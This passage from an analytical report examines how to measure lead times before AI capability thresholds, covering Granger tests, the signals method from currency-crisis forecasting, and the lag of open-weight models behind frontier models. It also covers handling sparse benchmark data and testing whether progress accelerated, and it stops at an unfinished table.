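If one series leads another only because both have a common cause, it can still serve as a warning as long as that cause keeps working in the same way. A bigger worry is that the lead may change. Emerson and Hendry (1996), in *An Evaluation of Forecasting Using Leading Indicators*, noted that statisticians frequently change the components of leading indexes. Clements and Hendry take this as a sign that the components don't lead systematically for long.

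Statisticians also revise indexes for the more innocent reason that the way an underlying series is produced has changed, as Marcellino (2005) points out in *Leading Indicators*. Benchmarks likewise drop out of use when models saturate them, and we can infer little from that about whether they used to lead. But Marcellino agrees that changing leads are the biggest problem in the field. He describes an index that the economists James Stock and Mark Watson built in 1989, with large weights on financial indicators that had worked very well in the 1980s. Those indicators were not much help in the recessions of 1990–91 and 2001.

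The recessions had different causes, which helps explain the failure. Marcellino attributes the early 1980s recessions mostly to tight monetary policy, the 1991 recession to falling confidence around the first Iraq war, and the 2001 recession to the end of a stock market bubble. An indicator that responds to interest rates would not give the same warning of all of them. Similarly, training compute gave little warning of the faster gains from reasoning models.

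Leads can also shrink simply because progress speeds up. If an indicator signals when the best model is 14 ECI points short of a capability threshold, its lead would have been 28 months at the growth rate before September 2024, about 6 points a year, and 12 months at the later rate of 14 points a year. The standard Granger test assumes a fixed lag, and *Variable-lag Granger Causality for Time Series Analysis* (2019) states that the test typically fails when the lag varies. The test could therefore give a weak result over a long record, even for an indicator that had led every time.

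Different indexes of the same economy can also have different lead times. *Leading Indexes*, a paper from Australia's central bank, used forecasting equations to estimate how far ahead two published indexes gave information about one measure of activity. It found two months for one index and six for the other, so a lead time estimated for one pair of series shouldn't be assumed to hold for a similar pair.

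### Tests on AI data

No published study appears to use lagged correlations or a Granger test to find out what leads AI capability. The closest example is about AI's effects on writing. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) used a Granger test to examine whether language model use helps predict how much the complexity of people's writing varies, in order to distinguish a lasting influence from a one-off shock.

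The study's procedure would also suit AI capability data. The researchers first checked each series for stationarity with the augmented Dickey-Fuller test, a standard way to detect a series that wanders like a random walk. They differenced the series that failed, and all passed after one round. They then used an F-test to compare forecasts with and without past AI use, and also ran a version of the test that allows for curved relationships.

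The main obstacle to running these tests on capability data is the small number of events. A frontier series changes only when a model sets a record. Three years of monthly data might contain 36 values but only ten increases, and filling in the other months adds no information. Methods for unevenly spaced data can use the actual release dates, but they don't increase the number of releases.

It is also hard to test whether one benchmark leads another. A new model can set records on a dozen benchmarks at once, so their scores jump together with no lag. If one score appears months after another, the testers may just have taken longer. An easy benchmark can still give early warning of progress on a hard one, because models reach 50% on the easy one long before they reach 50% on the hard one. This lead shows up in the dates when each series crosses a given level, rather than in correlations between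 their changes.

Correlation tests work better on series with frequent observations, such as chip rental prices and interest rates. An analyst could test whether chip rental prices lead AI companies' revenue, although revenue is reported less often.

### Scores without a fixed scale

Another weakness of all the tests based on the size of changes is that they treat a one-point gain as the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. There is little reason to think this is true of AI scores. The table shows four imaginary models, released six months apart, on three scales. The last column uses the success curve from the first section of the report, with b = 1.

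| Release | Time horizon (hours) | Doublings since the first model | Success on two-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| July 2025 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| January 2026 | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| July 2026 | 8 | 3 | 80% |
| Last gain divided by first gain | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |

The same models show accelerating progress when measured in hours, steady progress in doublings and slowing progress in success rates. But in every column, a model first reaches a four-hour horizon in January 2026, because four hours, two doublings and 67% are the same model's result in different units.

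This holds generally. If g is any rescaling that keeps better models above worse ones, then:

slope on the new scale = g′(s) × slope on the old scale
g(s) ≥ g(threshold) exactly when s ≥ threshold

Here s is the score and g′(s) is how much the new scale stretches the old one at s. The ratio of slopes at two different scores therefore depends on the scale. Changing the scale doesn't move the crossing dates, so their order and the number of months between them stay the same.

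A more sweeping sceptical argument from 2026 is that AI capability has no good y-axis at all. Scores can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. Even time horizons, which have a natural unit in minutes, give odd results when taken literally. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so the step between them would count as more progress than all of AI's progress up to Opus 4.5. The ECI's spacing of models depends on the assumption that every benchmark score follows the same S-shaped curve, and other curves would fit about as well but space the models differently.

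On this view, even the faster growth since 2024 could be partly an artefact of measurement. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and METR's scale joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones. Models improving at a steady rate could appear to speed up when they moved from the short tasks to the longer ones.

Epoch AI considers its index roughly linear in capability, or at least in how impressive models are. The index's close agreement with the logarithm of the time horizon supports this view, but both may share the same distortion, since test designers turned to multi-step reasoning just as reasoning models appeared. Early thermometers also gave different readings, and physicists arrived at a sound scale by improving their instruments and theory together. AI researchers might do the same, but the thermometers differed only slightly,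 whereas AI measures produce curves with different basic shapes.

Analysts can avoid much of this dispute by using crossing dates to measure lead times. Sharp bends are also fairly robust to the choice of scale, because a smooth rescaling multiplies the slopes just before and just after the bend by the same factor. However, a scale made by joining two sets of tests isn't smooth at the join, so an analyst who finds a bend there should check whether it also appears within each set alone. Correlations between changes are less robust, so analysts should compute them on more than one plausible scale. A threshold such as "twice as fast as before" is the most sensitive to scale, since the same models could cross it on one scale and never reach it on another.

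## Measuring lead times from past threshold crossings

Crossing dates are the same on any scale, so an analyst can measure lead times directly by listing past crossings and finding the signal that came before each one. This gives a separate lead time for every crossing. It also reveals crossings with no earlier signal and signals with no later crossing, which a correlation does not show.

The analyst needs to compile two lists separately. One is of the threshold crossings, dated by a rule fixed in advance, and the other is of every date on which the indicator passed its warning level. An analyst who instead starts from the crossings and searches backwards will find an early sign before nearly all of them, but will miss the signs that no crossing followed.

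The analyst then chooses a warning window, the period before a crossing in which a signal counts as correct, and matches the signals to the crossings. A crossing with no signal in its window is a miss, and a signal with no crossing after it is a false alarm. The analyst should report every lead time, because an average can hide the ones that were too short to act on.

### The signals method

In the late 1990s economists turned this kind of matching into a standard method for predicting currency crises. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart proposed in *Leading indicators of currency crises* to watch several indicators that tend to behave unusually before a crisis. Each indicator has a threshold, and a reading beyond it signals that a crisis may come within 24 months. They set the thresholds to balance the risk of many false signals against that of missing many crises.

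To score an indicator, the analyst sorts every month by whether the indicator was signalling and whether an event followed within the window. Here is an invented record of 40 months:

| | Inside a warning window | Outside one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 8 (A) | 5 (B) | 13 |
| No signal | 4 (C) | 23 (D) | 27 |
| Total | 12 | 28 | 40 |

The noise-to-signal ratio compares how often the indicator signals outside the windows with how often it signals inside them:

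noise-to-signal ratio = (B / (B + D)) / (A / (A + C)) = (5/28) / (8/12) ≈ 0.27

A ratio of 1 would mean that signals were equally common in both kinds of month and so carried no information. In this record, 8 of the 13 signals are right, or 62%, against a base rate of 12 months in 40, or 30%. The ratio connects the two figures:

odds of an event after a signal = odds beforehand / noise-to-signal ratio

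The odds before a signal are 12 to 28, and dividing them by the ratio gives odds of 8 to 5 after it. The same indicator would be less reliable where events are rarer. If only 4 months in 40 fell inside a window, a signal would raise the probability from 10% to just 29%, so most signals would be false.

A low ratio is not enough to make an indicator useful. If the threshold is so strict that the indicator signals in only one month, and that signal is right, the ratio is zero even though the indicator gave no signal in 11 of the 12 months when it should have.

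Counting months also overstates how much evidence the record contains. The 12 months inside windows might come from just two events, each with a six-month window. If the indicator turned on five months before the first event and three months before the second, and stayed on until each event, it produced eight correct months but only two lead times. The five wrong months could be one long false alarm or five short ones. An analyst should therefore report the number of events and the number of separate alarms beside the monthly table.

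The method has had mixed results on currency crises. In *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, Edison extended the system and found that it anticipated some of the 1997 and 1998 crises fairly well but had several weaknesses. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises* reports that her later work found many false alarms and no ability to predict exactly when a crisis would happen. The imprecise timing is unsurprising, because the signals use a 24-month window.

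A Bank of England paper, *Leading indicators of balance of payments crises*, describes a rival approach that estimates the probability of a crisis with a statistical model. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* cites a 1999 comparison in which such a model did only slightly better than the signals method, and both did better than guessing.

### Adapting the method to AI

A frontier series never falls, so once it passes a warning level, every later month also counts as a warning. An analyst can either count just the first month above the level or use a measure that can fall back below its own warning level, such as the gain in the ECI over the past six months.

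The window also has to be shorter. A time horizon that doubles every 131 days grows almost fiftyfold in 24 months, so some threshold crossing would follow nearly any signal.

Economists also had far more events to work with. Kaminsky (2000) examined 102 financial crises in 20 countries. The closest equivalent in AI is to pool crossings by different developers, since each reaches a given threshold on its own date. However, later companies can copy the first, so their lead times may be a poor guide to the lead time before the first crossing, which is usually the most important crossing.

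### What a handful of crossings can show

Suppose an indicator has given five warnings and an event followed every time. Its true hit rate could still be as low as 55%, because an indicator that is right 55% of the time has a 5% chance of being right five times in a row. This is a one-sided 95% bound, and for n correct warnings out of n it is:

lowest plausible hit rate = 0.05^(1/n)

| Warnings, all correct | True hit rate could be as low as |
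|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

One failure does a lot of damage. With four correct warnings out of five, the bound drops to 34%. (A warning that prompts people to prevent the event will also look like a failure.)

The lead times are just as uncertain. If the next lead comes from the same distribution as the n already observed, it has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being shorter than all of them. After five leads, the next has a one in six chance of being shorter than the shortest so far, which makes the shortest a poor guide to the worst case.

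Both calculations assume that the events are independent. If a new model passes five thresholds on the day of its release, the five crossings count as one event, and an analyst who counts them as five will be much too confident.

### Lenz's aircraft

Technology forecasters have also measured how many years one technology lags another on the same measure of performance. In 1962 Ralph Lenz, an engineer working for the US Air Force, compared the speeds of military and transport aircraft. Transports had reached each new speed some years after military aircraft, and by the 1950s the gap was about a decade. A plausible reason is that new engines and airframes usually went into military aircraft first. Lenz used the military trend to forecast transport speeds.

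Because both trends are in miles per hour, the same speed defines both crossings, so no adjustable constant can hide the lag.

The relation then broke down. The F-104, a fighter that could fly at twice the speed of sound, entered service in 1958, so a ten-year lag would have meant an equally fast airliner in about 1968. Concorde first carried paying passengers in 1976, 18 years after the fighter. It made its last commercial flight in 2003, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it. The SR-71, a reconnaissance aircraft, was flying at three times the speed of sound by the mid-1960s, and no airliner has matched that speed.

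Engineers knew how to build faster airliners, but high fuel costs and noise made them a poor business, and airlines mostly wanted cheaper seats. Military aircraft had shown what speeds were technically possible, but Lenz's method worked only if airlines kept wanting to fly faster.

### How long open-weight models take to catch up

The best-measured lags in AI are those of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, behind closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service. When a closed model crosses a threshold, it is a sign that an open-weight model may cross it later, without the developer's safeguards. Defenders can use the time in between to prepare.

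Epoch AI used the ECI to measure this lag for each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. It took the best open-weight model released by that day and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The time from that date to the day being measured averaged four months. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months for the period from 2023 onwards.

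The four-month figure depends on a lenient test. Epoch AI randomly resampled its benchmark data many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

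Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows the difference. It came out on April 20, 2026 with an ECI of 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). By best estimates, it was at least five months behind. But its score could plausibly have been anywhere from 148 to 159, so under the lenient test it could count as level with newer models.

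The gap in points also supports the longer estimate. Open-weight models trailed by eight ECI points on average, and the frontier takes about seven months to gain eight points at its recent rate of 14 a year.

In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese model, matched a model released six months before it in overall ability and one released four months before it in cybersecurity.

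CAISI's British counterpart, AISI, tested the same model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month estimate came from 70 short tasks, and the seven-month estimate came from simulated attacks on whole networks, where a model has to plan over many steps. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests.

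AISI also warned in July that it could not tell from its result whether open-weight models would match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made that spring. AISI's later *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tested both models on three new simulated networks and found that they performed about equally well. Mythos 5 came out in June 2026 and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the lag was about five months, within the range AISI gave in July. One success is far from proof, but few lead-time estimates in AI have been tested this way.

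The table collects the main estimates from the past 14 months, including two by Epoch AI on narrower skills.

| Published | Tester | What it tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, since 2023 | 3 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Five fields, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Overall ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 |
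| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
| December 2026 | AISI | Simulated network attacks, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 |

Models small enough for consumer hardware take longer to catch up with the frontier. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated, on a page that Longterm Wiki has copied, that a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI cautioned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks. The estimate is more than a year old and does not cover the 2026 models in the table.

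### One release, several lags

Estimates disagree partly because they measure the gap at different points in the release cycle. Suppose closed models pass a score of 100 in January, 110 in April and 115 in June, and the best open-weight model jumps from 95 to 110 in September. The lag is eight months at 100 and five months at 110. At 115 it is at least three months and still growing.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap on the day each open-weight model came out, at the score it had just reached, which is when the gap is smallest. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on an index from the company Artificial Analysis when its weights came out on November 4. No better open-weight model had followed by December 3, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Epoch AI's daily average includes these periods between releases.

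*How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis, instead counts every level that a new open-weight model passes, including the lowest. It explains in a reply to a reader that this is why a Moonshot release shows up as a ten-month gap, although the model itself was less far behind. Someone planning around a particular threshold should use lags measured this way, because nobody knows in advance whether the threshold will be near the top or bottom of the next jump.

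Raschka's figures also show how to choose events. He gives lags at release for five models: 64, 71, 95, 130 and 175 days. The longest is for Amazon's Ergo, which came out on December 1 with a lower score than Kimi K3.1 Pro already had, so it was not the first open-weight model to reach its level. Its lag measures how far Amazon is behind rather than when the ability became freely available. Of the other four lags, two are too short for safeguards that take 90 days. If the next lag comes from the same distribution as those four, it has a one in five chance of being shorter than 64 days.

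### Benchmark choice and tuning

The choice of tests can change the measured lag between models by months. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as models released two months before it. On CAISI's tests, which CAISI had committed to in advance and some of which are private, V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, released eight months before it. V4 Pro scored 44% on a private test that involves rewriting programs in another language, while GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On three competition mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, about the same as the leading models, but those tests are so close to saturation that they could hardly show a gap.

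Tuning to public benchmarks can also make a follower seem to have caught up sooner than it has. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones. Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and says this could make its own lag estimate too low.

Weak elicitation of the open-weight models makes the gap look too large instead. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of them, and thinks it probably underestimated their capabilities slightly.

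The trend in the gap can also depend on the benchmark. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a line to the gap on one index from Artificial Analysis and found that the line would reach zero on December 3, 2026. He doubted the result and repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks, where the average gap had stayed almost flat at just under five months. The gap had not closed by December 3, according to Raschka's 93-day figure from a related index.

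### Followers that have not caught up

An average of completed catch-ups leaves out the slowest cases, because they have no end date yet. If open-weight models matched three past thresholds after 3, 4 and 5 months and have still not matched a fourth after 9, the completed cases average 4 months. Counting the fourth as 9 months raises the average to 5.25, and the true figure will be at least that high. The median is safer here, since it is 4.5 months however long the fourth takes.

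UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot's model on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. The most serious outcome is an exploit that lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the flaws, while the leading models achieved it for 20 on average. An analyst recording lags in July 2026 could therefore have entered a number for the overall score, but only "not yet" for exploits that run any code.

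Two months later the entry became debatable. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reported that GLM-5.3, a new open-weight model, could build complete exploits on its own, five months after Anthropic announced the same ability in Mythos Preview. In October, however, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave GLM-5.3 a score of 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, below Mythos Preview's 165. GLM-5.3 had therefore caught up if the threshold was building a working exploit, but not if it was matching Mythos Preview's overall score. Some of the index's scores are also based on only a few tests.

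When closed developers keep their best models private, the dates those models first crossed a threshold are also missing. The public record then dates the crossing too late, so the gap between open-weight models and the strongest models in existence is larger than any of these estimates.

### Distillation

Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can shorten the measured lag without closing the gap evenly, because the follower learns most about the kinds of task that appear in those outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for that model's weakness at building exploits. Distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was about three months behind on a general index but had no success at the hardest exploits, though so could tuning to benchmarks.

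Distillation also makes the lag depend on access to the leading model. Rivals need to use a model to copy its outputs, and Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to a small group of partners. If closed developers restrict more of their models, or get better at detecting large-scale copying, followers that rely on distillation will probably take longer to catch up, and lags measured while access was easy will underestimate future lags. Restricting access will give defenders less extra time if followers come to rely less on distillation.

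## Working with few and irregular measurements

Most methods described so far need more data than exists for AI. Epoch AI scored 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, but only 17 set a record on its index, the ECI. The gaps between records ranged from 5 to 364 days. GPT-4 was the only model to set a record between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and Claude 3 Opus at the end of February 2024, so nearly two years of the frontier series depend on a single release.

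Few benchmarks last long enough to span such gaps, and most models are tested on only some of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) collected only 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

Testers also choose which models to measure. METR warns readers not to treat its list of time horizons as a complete record of the most capable models, and in August 2026 the list lacked GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.7. METR added Gemini 3 Pro 77 days after its release on November 18, 2025. Fithian notes that the series stopped with Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, and METR's next update came in late November.

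Developers also choose which results to publish. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says it limits this selection bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results. Ho and colleagues looked for the bias by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report with benchmarks they don't. Models scored higher on the reported ones by about two or three months' worth of progress, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

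### When both dates are ranges

Suppose a model released in January falls short of a capability threshold and one released in May passes it, but nobody tested the models in between. The indicator was below its warning level the previous November and above it in February. The lead time then has two limits:

shortest lead = earliest crossing − latest signal = January − February = −1 month
longest lead = latest crossing − earliest signal = May − November = 6 months

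The indicator may have led by up to half a year or lagged by up to a month, so we don't know which it did. If every date within each range were equally likely and the two dates were independent, the average lead would be 2.5 months and the chance of a lag would be 1 in 24. That low chance offers little reassurance, because it comes from the assumptions about the dates rather than from any measurement.

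A common shortcut is to date the signal and the crossing by their first positive tests, which gives a lead of three months (February to May). This is biased if testers check one series more often than the other. If they check the threshold every six months and the indicator every month, they see the crossing three months late on average and the signal half a month late, so the lead looks 2.5 months longer than it was.

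Statisticians call a date "interval-censored" when they know only the range it falls in. Medical researchers have the same problem when a patient tests negative at one visit and positive at the next. They don't pick a date inside the range. They look for the distribution of times that makes all the observed ranges most probable:

likelihood = [F(R₁) − F(L₁)] × [F(R₂) − F(L₂)] × …

L and R are the ends of each range, and F(x) is the probability that a lead is no longer than x. If an event hasn't happened yet, its term becomes 1 − F(L), so an open-weight model that still hasn't caught up can stay in the record.

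For example, suppose four past leads lie between −1 and 6 months, 2 and 5, 3 and 9, and 7 and 8. The first three ranges all include 3 to 5 months, but the fourth doesn't. Let p be the probability of a lead between 3 and 5 months, and 1 − p the probability of one between 7 and 8. The third range includes both intervals, so the likelihood is p × p × 1 × (1 − p). This is highest when p is two-thirds, so the best estimate is that two-thirds of leads fall between 3 and 5 months and one-third between 7 and 8. Averaging the midpoints would give 4.9 months and hide the fact that the leads can't all have been similar.

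This method assumes that the timing of tests is unrelated to the timing of the event. That assumption often fails in AI testing, because a tester may hurry to measure a model that looks unusually strong and skip one that looks ordinary.

Running one more test is often the easiest way to narrow the range of possible leads. In the first example, testing a model from March would shorten the range from seven months to five. If that model failed, the lead would be between 1 and 6 months, so the analyst would know that the indicator came first.

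### Filling the gaps

Correlation tests need values of both series at matching times, which AI data rarely provide. Analysts can fill the gaps or use a method that works without filling them. *The Discrete Correlation Function* (Edelson and Krolik, 1988) presents one such method, developed for astronomy. Every option relies on an assumption that can create a false pattern.

| Method | What it assumes | False pattern it can create |
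|---|---|---|
| Carrying the last value forward | Nothing changes until the next measurement | Stalls and sudden steps, and lags that only reflect late testing |
| Straight-line interpolation | Progress is steady between measurements | A rise before the model responsible for it came out |
| State-space model | Ability grows at a fairly regular pace, and scores measure it with random error | A sudden jump that looks like a gradual climb |
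| Gaussian process | Values close in time are similar, and the similarity fades at a set rate | Bumps or dips in long gaps |
| Edelson and Krolik's correlation | Both series keep the same average and spread | A correlation at almost every lag if both series are rising |

Carrying the last value forward is correct for the best publicly available model, since the public has nothing better until the next release, but wrong for a company's internal AI capability, which may grow for months before a release. It also turns 17 records into more than 1,400 daily values without adding information.

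Interpolation can create false early signals. GPT-3.5 has an ECI of 118.6, and GPT-4, released a year later, has 125.8. A straight line between them passes 122 in early September 2022, six months before any model scored that high. Nobody could have seen this signal then, because drawing the line requires GPT-4's score. Interpolation also makes a series look smoother than it is. An astronomy paper, *First long-term optical spectro-photometric monitoring of a binary black hole candidate E1821+643* (2016), warns that interpolation leads to strong overestimates of how long a series stays correlated with its past values.

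A state-space model treats the true ability as hidden and each score as an imperfect measurement of it. In its simplest form:

ability this month = ability last month + usual gain + random change
score = ability + measurement error

When a new score arrives, the model moves its estimate part of the way towards it:

new estimate = forecast + K × (score − forecast)
K = forecast variance / (forecast variance + measurement variance)

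If the forecast is 150 with a standard deviation of 3 and a new model scores 156, the estimate rises to 153 when the measurement error is also 3, and to 155.4 when the error is only 1. The forecast becomes less certain during a long gap, so the next score counts for more. If the analyst sets the random changes too small, a real jump will appear as a slow climb over several releases. The analyst should estimate each month's ability only from scores available by then, because using later scores brings back the problem with interpolation.

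Record scores also tend to be too high, because models often set records partly through luck. If five equally capable models each have a random error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. With ten models, it will be 3.1 points too high, so the frontier appears to rise as companies release more models, even if none of them is better.

A Gaussian process estimates the missing values from their neighbours. In the common version, the correlation between two values d months apart is:

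correlation = e^(−d² / 2ℓ²)

Here ℓ sets how fast the similarity fades. With ℓ at three months, the correlation is 0.61 between values three months apart and 0.14 between values six months apart. The paper on E1821+643 used this version to fill gaps in brightness measurements, and set the curve to return to the series' average when no data were near. This is reasonable for an object that brightens and fades but not for AI scores, which keep rising. The 17 ECI records average about 133. A Gaussian process given that average and the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would put the frontier at about 130 halfway in time between the two models, higher than either model's score. Removing the trend first largely prevents this.

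Edelson and Krolik wanted to measure how long light takes to travel from the centre of an active galaxy to the gas around it. The gas brightens some time after the centre does, but weather and the seasons interrupt the observations. Their method pairs every measurement a in one series with every measurement b in the other and calculates:

u = (a − ā)(b − b̄) / √((σₐ² − eₐ²)(σ_b² − e_b²))

The bars mark averages, σ is each series' standard deviation, and e is its measurement error. The method then groups the pairs by the time between the two measurements and averages u within each group. A high average in the group for 150 to 200 days suggests a delay of about that length.

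They tested it on simulated data with 58 unevenly spaced observations and gas 200 light-days from the centre. Interpolation produced peaks at delays of 0, 110 and 400 days. Their method produced one peak, at 150 days, with wide error bars. The false peak at zero came from errors that affected both series on the same night, and leaving out same-night pairs removes it. AI scores can also contain shared errors when a tester runs one model on two benchmarks with the same poor scaffold.

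The method has trouble with short records. When a group contains M pairs, even unrelated series produce averages of about 1/√M, positive or negative, which is 0.33 for nine pairs. *Variability of Active Galactic Nuclei* cautions that the method might entirely miss a real correlation in a small data set, though it is less likely than interpolation to find a false one. *A method for the estimation of the significance of cross-correlations* (2014) explains that standard significance tests don't apply because the averages can fall outside the usual range of −1 to 1. Later versions give pairs more weight the closer their spacing is to the lag in question, instead of sorting them into groups. *nufftcf* (2026), which describes software for such calculations, cites a comparison in which a bell-shaped weighting had the lowest or nearly the lowest error in almost all tests.

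For AI data, an analyst should remove the trend from both series and try at least two of these methods. A lead that appears only after interpolation probably comes from the interpolation.

### Joining short-lived benchmarks

A longer series gives every method more to work with. Item response models, the statistics behind the ECI, produce one by linking benchmarks through the models they have in common. Suppose an old and a new benchmark both have a slope of 0.1 on the ECI's scale, and only model A has taken both. The curve given earlier for expected scores can be turned round:

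capability − difficulty = ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

Model A scores 80% on the old benchmark, which puts it 13.9 points above that benchmark's difficulty. It scores 20% on the new benchmark, which puts it 13.9 points below that benchmark's difficulty. The new benchmark is therefore 27.7 points harder. If an older model scored 50% on the old benchmark and a newer model scores 50% on the new one, the two models are also 27.7 points apart, even though they were never tested on the same benchmark.

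The accuracy of the link depends on the models that provide it. If A's developer had tuned it to the old benchmark and raised its score there to 90%, the gap would grow to 35.8 points. This error of 8 points equals seven months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year. Real fits use many linking models, so one tuned model does less harm. Epoch AI says a model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included in the ECI.

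The slope also has to come from the data. Epoch AI gives the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model would have to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Ho and colleagues describe several weaknesses in their method. It probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. Splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. And a single number can't describe a model that is good at one thing and bad at another. Their fit predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a software engineering benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that involves images. The overall trend was fairly robust, however. When they repeatedly dropped random benchmarks, 95%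 of the estimated rates of progress stayed within about 20% of the main one.

### Did progress accelerate?

When there are few data points, different curves can fit them almost equally well. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes an alternative to METR's exponential trend using the same 15 frontier models. METR rejects an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, because its early part looks exponential and small changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

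Epoch AI's analysis of the 17 ECI records compared only a straight line and a line with one bend. The line with a bend fitted better, and the best-fitting date for the bend was April 8, 2024. In this version of the data, the frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. An acceleration was likely, but its date and size were uncertain. When Epoch AI randomly resampled the models and repeated the fit, the 90% range for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up ranged from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

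Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested the conclusion much more widely. It used four measures of capability:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools

It prepared each of them in four ways. One version kept only models that set a record when they came out. Another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The other two were daily series, one with the best score carried forward and one with straight lines between records. The straight lines prevent a run of frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

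Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each version:

| Curve | What it implies about progress |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Constant pace |
| Two separate lines | One pace for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Line with at most one bend | One change of pace, if the data support it |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | Pace rises steadily |
| Power law | Pace rises as a power of time |
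| Exponential | Pace grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | Capability becomes infinite on a finite date |

To compare the curves, Epoch AI used expanding-window validation. It fitted each curve to the early data, starting with at least four or five points, and measured how well the curve predicted later scores. It then added one more observation and repeated the process. Epoch AI decided in advance that its main measure would be errors over the next six months. It also checked whether removing a single model, or a tenth of the daily values, would change which curve ranked first.

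Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the conclusion held for all four ways of preparing the data. Across those three, the best predictor was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best.

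The study is better evidence that progress sped up than of its current rate. On each measure, several other accelerating curves predicted about as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. A straight line and a hyperbola would give very different dates for reaching a threshold two years away. The two-line curve also benefits from hindsight, since an analyst in the summer of 2024 couldn't have known that a new kind of model was about to arrive. "Reasoning" covers several changes made within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer.

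WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, perhaps because developers have not trained models for such restricted conditions, or because about a year of scores from before reasoning models is too little data to show a bend. The three measures that did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. They may not be independent confirmations, since *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the ECI and the time horizon could share a measurement fault.

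### How long an acceleration takes to show

Epoch AI was looking back over two years or more. Someone watching for a new acceleration needs to know how soon it would be visible. Suppose the ECI frontier normally rises by 1.25 points a month, scores have a random error of 2 points, and a new model comes out every two months. The pace then doubles to 2.5 points a month. An analyst who fits a line to the models on the new trend gets a slope with this standard error:

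standard error = noise / (spacing × √(n(n² − 1) / 12))

Here n is the number of models on the new trend. The extra slope is 1.25 points a month, and the analyst wants it to be at least twice its standard error.

| Models on the new trend | Months since the first | Standard error of the slope | Extra slope, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
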